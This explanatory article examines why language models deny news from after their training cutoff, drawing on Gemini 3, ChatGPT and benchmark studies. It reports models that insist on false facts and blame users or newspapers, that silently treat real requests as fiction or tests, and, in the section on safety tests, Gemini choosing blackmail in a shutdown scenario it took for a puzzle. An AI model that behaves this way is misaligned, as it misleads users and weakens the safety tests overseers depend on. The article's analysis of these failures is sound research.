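# Why language models disbelieve news about AI that postdates their training

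## Training cutoffs and the ways a model can respond to later news

A large language model is a computer program that generates text and the main component of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer trains it on a large collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts the next fragment of a word well. The collection ends at some date, called the training cutoff. People then use the finished model for months or years, and ask it about elections, deaths, products and discoveries that came after that date. Some models accept the user's account of the news, some reply that they cannot tell whether it is true, and some deny that the event happened. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, refused to accept what year it was. News about AI itself seems to provoke this disbelief especially easily.

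### How stored knowledge comes to end at a date

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A program that must predict the word after "the capital of Peru is" does better if its parameters encode "Lima". A model's stored knowledge is what it can reproduce from its parameters alone. Anything else has to come from the context, which is the text the model receives in a conversation, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions and any search results. Conversations don't change the parameters. Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but they rarely do. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that this is impractical for large models and can damage what the model learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model therefore tends to keep the same training cutoff until a successor replaces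 it.

Developers use two dates to describe where a model's training data ends. The training cutoff is the date after which the data contains no text. The reliable knowledge cutoff is often earlier, and Anthropic's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines it as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff and July 2025 as the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that the public web text in the training mix ran only to February 2025 and that the company added other kinds of data, such as non-public material from third parties, which probably explains the gap. Yet Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives only the July 2025 date for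 this model. Someone who relies on that page could expect the model to have a working knowledge of spring 2025 and find that it knows only fragments.

Even the newest models are used at least five months after their training cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling models, and it is now December. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, a little over four months before the model's launch on 8 September. The gap grows for as long as a model stays on sale. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud service will not withdraw the model before 8 September 2027, more than sixteen months after its cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows a similar gap, with a cutoff in January 2026 and no retirement before June 2027.

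### Where the knowledge stops in practice

Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, set out to check developers' stated training cutoffs from the outside. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them, and manually selected the 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare). Each tested model receives all the questions, about seven for every week of news, and is told to be concise, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" when that is the case. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance,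 was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then order the scores by date and look for sudden drops. Their algorithm, PELT, splits the series into stretches with different averages, and adds a split only when the improvement in fit exceeds a fixed penalty. The results for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, are close to the expected pattern. The average stays near 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024 and then drops, while the share of refusals rises from 6.5% to 77%. The drop matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024.

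Claude Sonnet 4's average falls in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like this reflect phases of training, with a first large run on text up to early 2023 followed by selective updates. Google DeepMind reports something similar in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), its official description of that model. The company gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, now almost two years ago. Training phases may not be the whole explanation, though, because models from nine developers in the Lodz results show a fall in the same month, February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase together. A shared source of web text, or a batch of harder questions from that month onwards, would better explain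 the coincidence.

A more general reason that a model's knowledge thins out before its cutoff is that people also keep writing about an event long after it happens. A court ruling gets news reports in its first week, then commentary, then an encyclopedia article, and eventually passing mentions in thousands of pages about other subjects. A collection that closes three months after the ruling holds the first reports and little of the rest. Web archives add to the imbalance because a crawl from this year picks up many pages from earlier years. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, whose work Pęzik and colleagues summarise, found that old material in the web archive Common Crawl, together with failures to remove duplicates, shifts a model's effective cutoff away from the stated one.

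This probably also explains why a model with no date in its context tends to place the present too early. It has to infer the date from what it has learned, and it has learned little about the last months before the cutoff. The training data also cannot show how long after the cutoff someone will be using the model. The available evidence is indirect, because it concerns the cutoffs that models state for themselves, not their guesses at today's date. In the Lodz tests, more than half of the models stated a cutoff earlier than the last one the benchmark detected. Grok 4's answer was about a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021, two years before the measured cutoff. If it took that month for the present, it was almost four years behind on the day of its release. Some models, including Meta's Llama models, stated dates later than the measured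 ones. September 2021 is also the cutoff OpenAI declared for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and one of Google's models gave the same date. Some models may therefore be repeating ChatGPT's old disclaimers, which spread widely on the web.

Models respond very differently to questions from beyond the boundary. After the last detected fall, refusals ranged from 13% of questions for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for its Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pęzik and colleagues connect low refusal rates with small size, but their own figures make that doubtful. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, refused 92%, while the far larger GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32%. The later stage of training, in which developers teach a model how to behave in conversation, seems to be the better explanation. A pair of related models also suggests this. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model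 attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. A Polish model made by training that one further answered far more freely, and it scored zero on 81% of 252 questions from after its cutoff.

A refusal, then, partly reflects habit and only partly what the model has stored. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a small demonstration with GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then added a system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation, saying only that the cutoff was November 2023, and the model gave the right date, 15 November, and the right city. Paleka and colleagues concede that it may have been guessing, because the press was already discussing a November visit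 in October, but changing the stated cutoff was still enough to produce a confident answer.

### Later events as improbable text

These habits rest on something more basic, which researchers can measure without asking the model for an opinion. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and it should assign a low one to a description of an event that conflicts with its training data. This is hard to test on modern models because so few events postdate their cutoffs. To get around this, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model only on English text from 1700 to 1913, most of it from digitised library books. They then gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines, each with its year.

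Their measure of surprise is the number of bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) ÷ length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter, and each additional bit means that the model gave the text half the probability. The average was 1.235 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.604 for later events. Over 100 letters, the difference adds up to about 37 bits, so a description of a later event is more than a hundred billion times less probable under the model than an equally long description of an earlier one. The average for Llama 3.1, a modern model that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, stayed roughly level across the same centuries, so descriptions of later events are not inherently harder to predict. The curve for the 1913 model also begins to rise shortly before its cutoff, as one would expect if its training data covers the final years thinly.

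Some of this surprise must come from vocabulary. A model that was never trained on the word "television" will assign a low probability to a sentence about television whether or not the sentence is true. That low probability is not yet disbelief, because this version of the model has had no training in conversation and takes no position on anything. But it is the basis for a low prior, the probability a model gives to a claim before it considers the evidence at hand, and every true report from after the cutoff starts with that disadvantage.

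### Four responses to one claim

Suppose a model's training data ends in January 2026. In October 2026, a user tells it that OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra last month and asks for help writing a note to colleagues about switching to it. The claim is true, but the model did not learn about the release in training.

Acceptance means taking the claim as a premise and doing the task. A model that accepts the claim can still admit that it lacks details. It might reply, "Here is a draft. I don't have details of GPT-6 Astra, so I've left gaps for the price and your test results."

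A more reserved model is agnostic and says it can neither confirm nor deny the claim. It might say, "My training data ends before September 2026, so I can't tell whether that release happened. If you paste the announcement, I'll work from it." This answer is accurate, but it is tiresome if it comes up in every conversation.

A denial is a claim that a real event did not happen or that a real thing does not exist, such as "OpenAI has no model called GPT-6 Astra. You may have seen a rumour or a fake announcement." The user now has a false statement to deal with, and the note is still unwritten.

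Playing along is the hardest of the four responses to notice, because the visible reply can be identical to an acceptance. The difference is in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer: "This model doesn't exist, so the user must be setting up a hypothetical. I'll answer within the scenario." Many products show users only a summary of the trace, or none of it. A model that treats the conversation as fiction has little reason to be careful about facts, and may fill gaps in the note with a made-up price.

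Every model is ignorant of events after its cutoff, but a model that denies such an event also wrongly infers "this did not happen" from "I have no record of this". That inference is often sound for older events. If a famous event of 2019 had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving no trace in the training data, then finding no trace should cut the odds that it happened by a factor of a hundred. But the training data will contain no trace of an event after the cutoff whether or not it happened, so the absence of a trace is no evidence at all. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, so a missing record from that period is some evidence, but weaker than it would be for an older event. This is one reason a model's exact cutoff matters.

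Inventing facts is a different error from denying them. A model invents a fact when it is asked who won a match after its cutoff and supplies a false name, and it denies one when it rejects something true. Training a model to distrust whatever it cannot recall should reduce invention but could well increase denial. The benchmark from Lodz mostly records refusals and inventions, since it asks questions and never tells a model any news. The researchers mention one borderline answer. A model asked when the boxer George Foreman died, which was in March 2025, might reply that he is still alive. That is a denial, though not one prompted by anyone's claim. Developers have begun to guard against denial case by case. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, as Simon Willison quotes it on his blog, includes an instruction not to deny one particular event from after the cutoff.

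### Why news about AI is a hard case

Most news from after a model's training cutoff is of a familiar kind, such as an election result, a death or a new phone, and the model can accept it without revising much else. AI news is different, partly because there is so much of it. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its model descriptions, has sixteen entries for the Gemini family alone dated between February and early November 2026. If a model's training data stops in January 2026, it probably covers none of them, and the model's information about the newest Gemini will be wrong within weeks of the cutoff.

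News about AI is also more likely to contradict what the model has learned. Text about AI describes the systems that existed when it was written, and people have had longer to write about older systems. The training data is therefore full of accounts of what AI cannot do, many of them accurate when written, with nothing to show when they became outdated. Unlike a report of an election result, a report that an AI system has just done one of these things contradicts thousands of pages of training data.

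Past hype about AI is another reason for this disbelief. For years people have announced breakthroughs that did not hold up under scrutiny and spread rumours of models that did not exist. Careful writers corrected them, and a model trained on those corrections learns that a startling claim about AI with an unfamiliar product name is probably exaggerated or false. This is a sensible rule, and it is usually right about the text the model has seen. But a real advance from after the cutoff also comes with a startling claim and an unfamiliar name, and nothing in the model's stored knowledge can distinguish it from a hoax.

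## Gemini 3 refuses to accept the year and reads AI news as fiction

### Andrej Karpathy's argument about the date

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access a day early and posted on X about his most amusing conversation with the model. He had told it that the date was 17 November 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model insisted it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it.

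Karpathy tried to prove the date by giving the model news articles, images and Google search results from 2025, but it replied that he had faked them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that the images were AI-generated.

Karpathy later noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool, so everything the model had received about 2025 had come from him. With the tool on, Gemini 3 ran its own searches and accepted that it was 2025. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote. It confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including those about Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

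Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff, so the model's training data lacked about ten months of news. The known limitations it lists include hallucinations, occasional slowness and the cutoff itself, but not a tendency to dispute the date.

This is one person's account, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, that could help explain why the model rejected the date he gave. But Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) also mentions X users who had tried to convince language models of facts such as who a country's leader was.

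The previous Gemini generation had the same problem. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The reasoning trace lists four possible explanations: the user made a typo, which is rated most likely, sincerely believes it is 2025, is testing the model, or has a computer with the wrong date. The possibility that the user is right is not among them. The model's reply cites an "internal system clock", which language models do not have. Another participant had asked for help with a fault in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. The model kept blaming a wrong date on the machine, which led that person to look for the cause in the wrong place.

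### Why better evidence looked like better forgery

The reasoning that defeated Karpathy's evidence is partly sound. Suppose the model weighs two hypotheses: R, that the year really is 2025, and F, that the user is forging material to make it look that way. Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence E changes the odds between them:

P(R | E) ÷ P(F | E) = [P(R) ÷ P(F)] × [P(E | R) ÷ P(E | F)]

The last bracket, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. We would expect a realistic article dated November 2025 if it is November 2025, but we would expect the same from a skilled forger, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. A more realistic article doesn't help, because it only implies a more skilled forger.

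A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, though, so it cannot create suspicion. If Gemini 3 had started at 50 to 1 in favour of the user's date, it would have stayed there after ten articles that it considered worthless as proof. It stayed convinced of trickery because it started out close to that conclusion, and that starting point was wrong. Few people lie to a chatbot about the year. Models tend to place the present too early, but given how long they stay in use, a date ten months past the cutoff is about what a model should expect. Gemini 2.5 is the extreme case because its list of explanations left out the truth. That amounts to giving the truth a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

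Gemini 3 also got the likelihoods wrong. An honest user can paste in ten articles within minutes, while a forger has to produce ten that agree with one another, the Wikipedia entries and the image results, just to fool a chatbot. If a forger is only 80% as likely as an honest user to supply each further item, ten items shift the odds about ninefold towards honesty. The model seems to have treated forgery as effortless. It also treated the year as 2024, when tools for faking pictures and pages were worse than in 2025, so a large collection of convincing fakes should have been harder to explain.

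The "dead giveaways" involve a different mistake. An odd detail in a thumbnail is evidence of forgery only if such details are more common in fakes than in real thumbnails, and real thumbnails are small, heavily compressed and full of odd details. There is also a problem with treating flaws as proof of a careless forger and polish as proof of a careful one, since every possible article then counts towards forgery. Probability theory rules this out:

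P(F) = P(F | flawed) × P(flawed) + P(F | polished) × P(polished)

The probability of forgery that a model assigns before examining an article must equal the average of the probabilities it might assign afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. A model that would treat flaws in the article as evidence of forgery must therefore treat polish as evidence against it.

The model was right to discount the quantity of evidence in one respect, because ten articles supplied by one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Search results, however, come through a channel the user does not control. A prankster cannot easily make Google return a year's worth of consistent false news, so such results are very improbable under F and should outweigh even a strong suspicion. This is probably why the model accepted headlines from the search tool after rejecting the same ones from Karpathy.

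But search helps only if the model suspects the user of deceiving it. If the model instead suspects that its developer has built the whole situation as a test, the search results could be fake too. The likelihood ratio then goes back to about 1, and nothing the model could read would change its mind. Users of Gemini 3 soon ran into this version of the problem.

### A newsletter edited as fiction

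Alice Blair writes a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. In November 2025 she used Gemini 3 to edit it and read the lightly summarised reasoning trace that Google shows to users. She published what she found on the forum LessWrong, under the title "Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated". ("Contaminated" refers to a separate complaint, that the model could recite a marker string which test designers put in their files so that developers can exclude them from training. Dave Orr of Google replied that the company filters by the content of the tests instead of by the string.)

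The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its trace, the model treated that date as being in the future and put the real year at 2023 or 2024, so it classed the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, as fictional, and planned to work "within this imagined future".

Blair then received the editing suggestions she had asked for, with no hint that the model had treated her reporting as fiction. The suggestions may well have been good, but because of that misreading, the model set out to edit for flow, clarity and internal consistency, which are sensible aims for a short story. An editor of nonfiction should also query a wrong figure or a misdated product release, but there is little reason to do that when treating the piece as fiction.

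When Blair also asked the model directly about its situation, it often put the probability that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. Sometimes it searched the web to settle the question and came back more convinced, which makes sense if it thought the search tool was part of the simulation. During a casual coding task, its estimates that it was in an evaluation ranged from 10% to 65%. These numbers need some caution, because hardly anyone outside a test asks a model how likely it is to be in one, so being asked is a hint that it is in one. The editing traces are better evidence, since Blair mentioned nothing about tests or simulations in that request. Another user reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of ordinary sessions in Cursor, an AI code editor, and sometimes doubted the search results too.

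### Four questions with the search tool on

The problem persisted three months later. The blogger Jeff Kaufman was using Gemini 3 Pro at work alongside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from 12 February 2026 that also appeared on LessWrong, he describes asking Gemini a few short questions and reading its reasoning. The model had search results in its context.

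He first asked who leads the Department of War, and the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its trace, it had called the news results "red flags" because they were dated 2026 and referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. It wrote that this combination "screams alternate reality or satire".

Kaufman then asked which language models were at the frontier. The search results mentioned Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, which Kaufman was using at work. In its trace, Gemini 3 described both as speculative models from "fictional projections". It then began to analyse how such projections affect people's expectations of AI, which Kaufman had not asked about.

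Another question concerned the vice president hosting an episode of The Charlie Kirk Show from the White House. In its trace, the model wrote that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handles made-up events. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the model took this as further evidence that the scenario was staged. It decided to answer as if the results were real and to add a disclaimer only if necessary.

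The last question was about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered a wrongly set clock, a request for predictions, and the possibility that it was "a future model with future data". It decided that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were current news. This was the riskiest of the four plans because, if the search had returned little, the model could have filled the gaps with plausible predictions and presented them as fact.

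Kaufman quotes only the first of the final answers, but he says Gemini nearly always arrives at something reasonable after spending a lot of time and text working out a hypothetical. This is not very surprising, because all four questions can be answered by restating the search results, and a model can do that equally well whether it believes them or is playing along. Whether it believes them should matter when the results are incomplete, or when the user asks whether a claim is plausible.

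The 2026 forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* may be an example of Gemini rejecting the current date. A user was converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, when Gemini offered to add links supporting some statements about a war. Every link led to a missing page, and Gemini then explained that it had taken 2026 for the future. When the user asked the ordinary Gemini app, it supplied several good, current links. Disbelief in the date may not have been the cause, since models also invent links for other reasons, and a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence.

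### Where the habit comes from

Blair suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that earns a high score. Many of those tasks resemble tests. If Gemini 3 had a great deal of this training, she argues, it may have learned to expect a test everywhere, and nobody at Google DeepMind would have removed the habit if it also improved the scores. Google DeepMind says in the model card that it used reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data, but the developers of most comparable models say the same.

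Google DeepMind's own experiments point to a different stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the company's interpretability researchers took copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained on a large body of text, gave them supervised fine-tuning and no other training, and compared them with the released models. The two sets scored very similarly across a range of safety tests, including one that measures how often a model recognises an evaluation. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not extend the finding to other companies' models. For Gemini, though, it makes it unlikely that the released models' own reinforcement learning is the main source of the suspicion.

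*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, by the same team, examines disbelief in the date. It uses 800 prompts that ask a model to summarise documents dated 2026, and a second model checks whether the reasoning or the answer expresses doubt that it is 2026. To find out where the doubt comes from, the researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only the example answers. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not doubt the date.

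The newly trained model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers. The doubt largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's original answers instead, and answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 showed the same contrast with Gemini's. The prompts and the underlying model were identical, so the difference must come from the answers. Gemini 3 Flash can evidently learn to doubt the date by imitating a model that already does.

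The researchers then looked for the examples responsible for the doubt. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those cases and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubt, while using Olmo's for those cases and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Yet when the researchers kept Gemini's answers and deleted the 734 cases, almost nothing changed. They think the doubt comes most strongly from the examples with dates but also fits Gemini's general writing style, so a model trained without those examples fills in the missing behavior to match that style. Replacing the examples with answers from a model that accepts the date worked much better than deleting them.

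None of this completely rules out reinforcement learning. An older Gemini might have picked up the habit through reinforcement learning and passed it on through answers used to train its successors. Google DeepMind confirms in *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that reasoning models, not people, write the reasoning traces it uses for supervised fine-tuning. It does not name those models, so this explanation remains a guess.

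Artificial test settings are another possible cause, and the evidence for this is suggestive. The framework report quotes several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in a synthetic environment. In one, the stated time is 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024, but an email the model has just sent is timestamped two hours later. The model attributes this to a possible "simulation artifact" and carries on without mentioning it. The guess was correct, but a model that meets many such environments could reasonably learn to treat a date that doesn't fit as a sign that the situation is staged, and then apply that rule to a real user in a year it doesn't recognise. Google DeepMind also searched outputs from training and found a response to a seemingly contradictory task in which the model wrote, "My trust in reality is fading." The company calls this early work. It shows that such reactions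 occurred during training, but not that they caused the trouble with dates.

One result from the fine-tuning experiments counts against a simple version of this explanation. The model that sorted the 10,000 cases judged that in 2,327 of them, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping those answers affected disbelief in the date no more than their number would predict, so general talk of simulations doesn't seem to be what teaches a model to doubt the year. Doubting the year and suspecting a simulation may be partly separate habits that appear together only in conversation, where a model that cannot accept the date needs to explain it and can easily suppose it is being tested.

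The explanation with the weakest support, raised by a LessWrong commenter under Kaufman's post, is that training a model to resist prompt injection might also make it distrust true but surprising text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will follow them. Google DeepMind does defend Gemini against such attacks, but several of the measures it lists, such as filters for suspicious content and requests for user confirmation, don't require changing the model. No experiment has linked these defenses to beliefs about the date. The explanation would fit Karpathy's conversation, where the material the model doubted came from pasted articles, but it fits Blair's poorly because the date was in the system prompt, which this kind of training should teach a model to trust.

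Gemini 3 Pro was also unusually unlikely to admit that it didn't know something. When the testing company Artificial Analysis asked it factual questions at launch, 88% of its failures were wrong answers and the other 12% were admissions that it didn't know. For Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong answers made up 26% of failures. A model that rarely says it can't tell will mostly respond to an unfamiliar year by accepting it, denying it or playing along.

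### When a model takes real life for a test

Developers check a model's safety by putting it in invented situations and observing what it does. The usual worry is that the model will recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers would then learn little from a good result, though they could still learn from a bad one because the model's real behaviour should be at least as bad.

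Gemini does not fit this pattern, as the Google DeepMind interpretability team found in an earlier post in the same series. The team ran it through three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. A judge model read the full reasoning traces and picked out the runs in which Gemini clearly regarded the situation as staged. In those runs, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as overall. It behaved better than average when it suspected a safety test or a trap, and worse when it suspected a puzzle or a simulation.

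In one scenario, Gemini plays a company's AI assistant and learns from emails that an executive who is about to erase it is having an affair. In one trace, it calls this a "classic puzzle setup" and concludes that the solution is blackmail. In another, it writes that it can "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the team ran for comparison, reliably refused to act unethically in all these settings. Google DeepMind presents the pattern as an association because it has not shown that treating a scenario as a puzzle makes Gemini misbehave. If the link is causal, test results may make the model look worse or better than it is in real use.

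Disbelief in the date matters because it leads the model to mistake real situations for simulations. Blair and Kaufman made ordinary requests for edits and answers, and Gemini treated them as simulated, a judgment associated with worse behaviour in the tests. Little was at stake in those requests, but the same mistake would be more serious in an agent, a model that acts on its own with access to someone's email or files. If the agent concluded from the date that its surroundings were fake, it might send a message or delete a folder as if doing so had no real consequences.

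Gemini's suspicion that it is being tested varies, ranging from 10% to 65% on a casual coding task, so its behavior in tests may not represent its behavior in real use. If it were equally suspicious everywhere, it would at least behave the same way in both. Some of Kaufman's readers joked that a model that always suspects a test will always behave well, but that would work only if it always suspected a test of its ethics. Safety testers also commonly look at how often a model mentions being tested to judge how far they can trust a result. This is less informative if the model makes the same remark about a real newsletter.

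### Later Gemini models

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that Blair and Kaufman used, still doubts the date. In Google DeepMind's test with 800 prompts, it did so more often than the copies of Gemini 3 Flash trained on its answers. Google's open Gemma models have the problem too, although it may not be limited to Google's models. One LessWrong commenter found in a quick comparison that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 doubted the date only slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

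In *Prompt design strategies*, Google now advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to work around the problem by adding an instruction to follow the stated current time in searches, ending with "Remember it is 2026 this year." It also suggests a separate line giving the knowledge cutoff as January 2025. The cutoff line may be more useful, because it gives the model an explanation other than fiction for why the news looks unfamiliar. Blair's and Kaufman's conversations both show that Gemini can read a date on its own as part of a fiction. Google does not report how well either line works. In an older forum thread about Gemini, *Time craziness from the past* (2025), one participant recommended putting the date in the system instructions, and another replied that it still didn't work.

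These tests and reports do not cover Gemini 4, so they leave open whether the newest models still have the habit. A later training cutoff alone would not show that the habit is gone, because the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a newer model could still learn the doubt from an older model's answers.

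## ChatGPT denies the capture of Nicolás Maduro and a Nobel Peace Prize

Models also deny later events that have nothing to do with AI. In the first week of January 2026, ChatGPT denied two true pieces of news about Venezuelan politics, one a few hours old and the other three months old. In both cases it suggested how the user might have become confused.

### The raid on Caracas

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine Wired, asked several chatbots about it that day.

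In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the chatbots' answers. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, an AI search engine, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right. No model's training data could have included a raid from that morning, so both must have looked it up.

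The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid, and Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for such systems. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. The center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain why the answer changed. The article blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, and calls it a product defect when a chatbot fails to search for the answer to a plain question about current events.

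This argument shows that a model with an old cutoff can still answer correctly, but the cutoff is why ChatGPT needed to search. The failure to search doesn't fully explain the denial either, because ChatGPT could have replied without searching that its information ended in September 2024 and that it couldn't tell.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on the answer, which may have relied on old data as a result. If surprising claims tend to set off that flag, Perplexity will use the least computing power on the questions where old data is most likely to be wrong. CJR seems too generous in calling the answer technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025. That date applied only to Maduro's being president, and the same answer flatly denied that there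 had been an invasion.

Marcus thinks these errors are inherent in language models because the models lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise. ChatGPT gave him the right answer a couple of hours after Barrett's test, and he suspects that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem by hand. He offers no evidence of a patch, and it would explain the change just as well if ChatGPT had searched the web before answering him. If there was a patch, it may not have worked in every conversation. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, recounts a long conversation in which ChatGPT denied the capture.

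### A prize three months old

The Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize on 10 October 2025 (Kate Bartlett, NPR, *Venezuela’s opposition leader María Corina Machado wins 2025 Nobel Peace Prize*). On 6 January 2026, the ethicist Brian Earp read about the prize in a New York Times article and asked ChatGPT 5.2 why Machado had received it. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

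ChatGPT answered that Machado had not won the Nobel. It said that she had shared the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024 with Edmundo González Urrutia, and that people often loosely call this a peace prize. She did share the Sakharov Prize, which made the correction sound well informed.

Earp then pasted in the sentence from the New York Times. ChatGPT called it "factually wrong" and repeated its denial. It suggested that the newspaper had either mixed up the two prizes or misstated the fact, and it recommended a correction because the error "materially misleads readers". Earp began to wonder whether the newspaper and his own memory of the headlines were both wrong. He searched Google and sent ChatGPT a screenshot of what he found. By his account, when he pushed back, the model kept denying the prize and giving plausible explanations of why he was mistaken.

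Gemini had accused Andrej Karpathy of forging his articles. ChatGPT accepted that Earp's quotation was real and blamed the journalists instead. This explanation is more plausible than forgery but still unlikely, because major newspapers rarely misreport the winner of the latest Nobel Peace Prize, while models often have no record of a recent prize.

The Sakharov Prize should also have counted in Earp's favour. Malala Yousafzai and Denis Mukwege both won it before they won the Nobel, so an earlier Sakharov Prize makes a later Nobel somewhat more likely. ChatGPT used it only to explain the supposed mix-up. A model that knows a lot about a subject up to its cutoff can always find a fact like this, which will make its denials more persuasive.

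### Deciding whether to search

A chatbot with a search tool does not search for every message. The model, or a separate routing program, first judges whether stored knowledge is enough, and AI companies don't disclose exactly how this works. A sensible rule would be to search when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the stored answer is wrong, L is the harm a wrong answer would do, and c is the cost of a search in money and delay. Suppose a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary search. The chatbot should then search whenever p is above 1%. If a president has a 5% chance of unexpectedly losing office in any given year, the chance over fifteen months is about 6%, so even a simple question about who governs Venezuela would call for a search.

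The hard part is estimating p. Many pages in the training data name Maduro as president and none reports his capture, so a model will be very confident that he is in office. But this confidence reflects how well the sources agreed before the cutoff, and it doesn't fall as the months pass. A model that relies on it will set p close to zero and skip the search that would have corrected the mistake. The user's question should also have raised p, because people seldom ask about a president's capture when nothing has happened.

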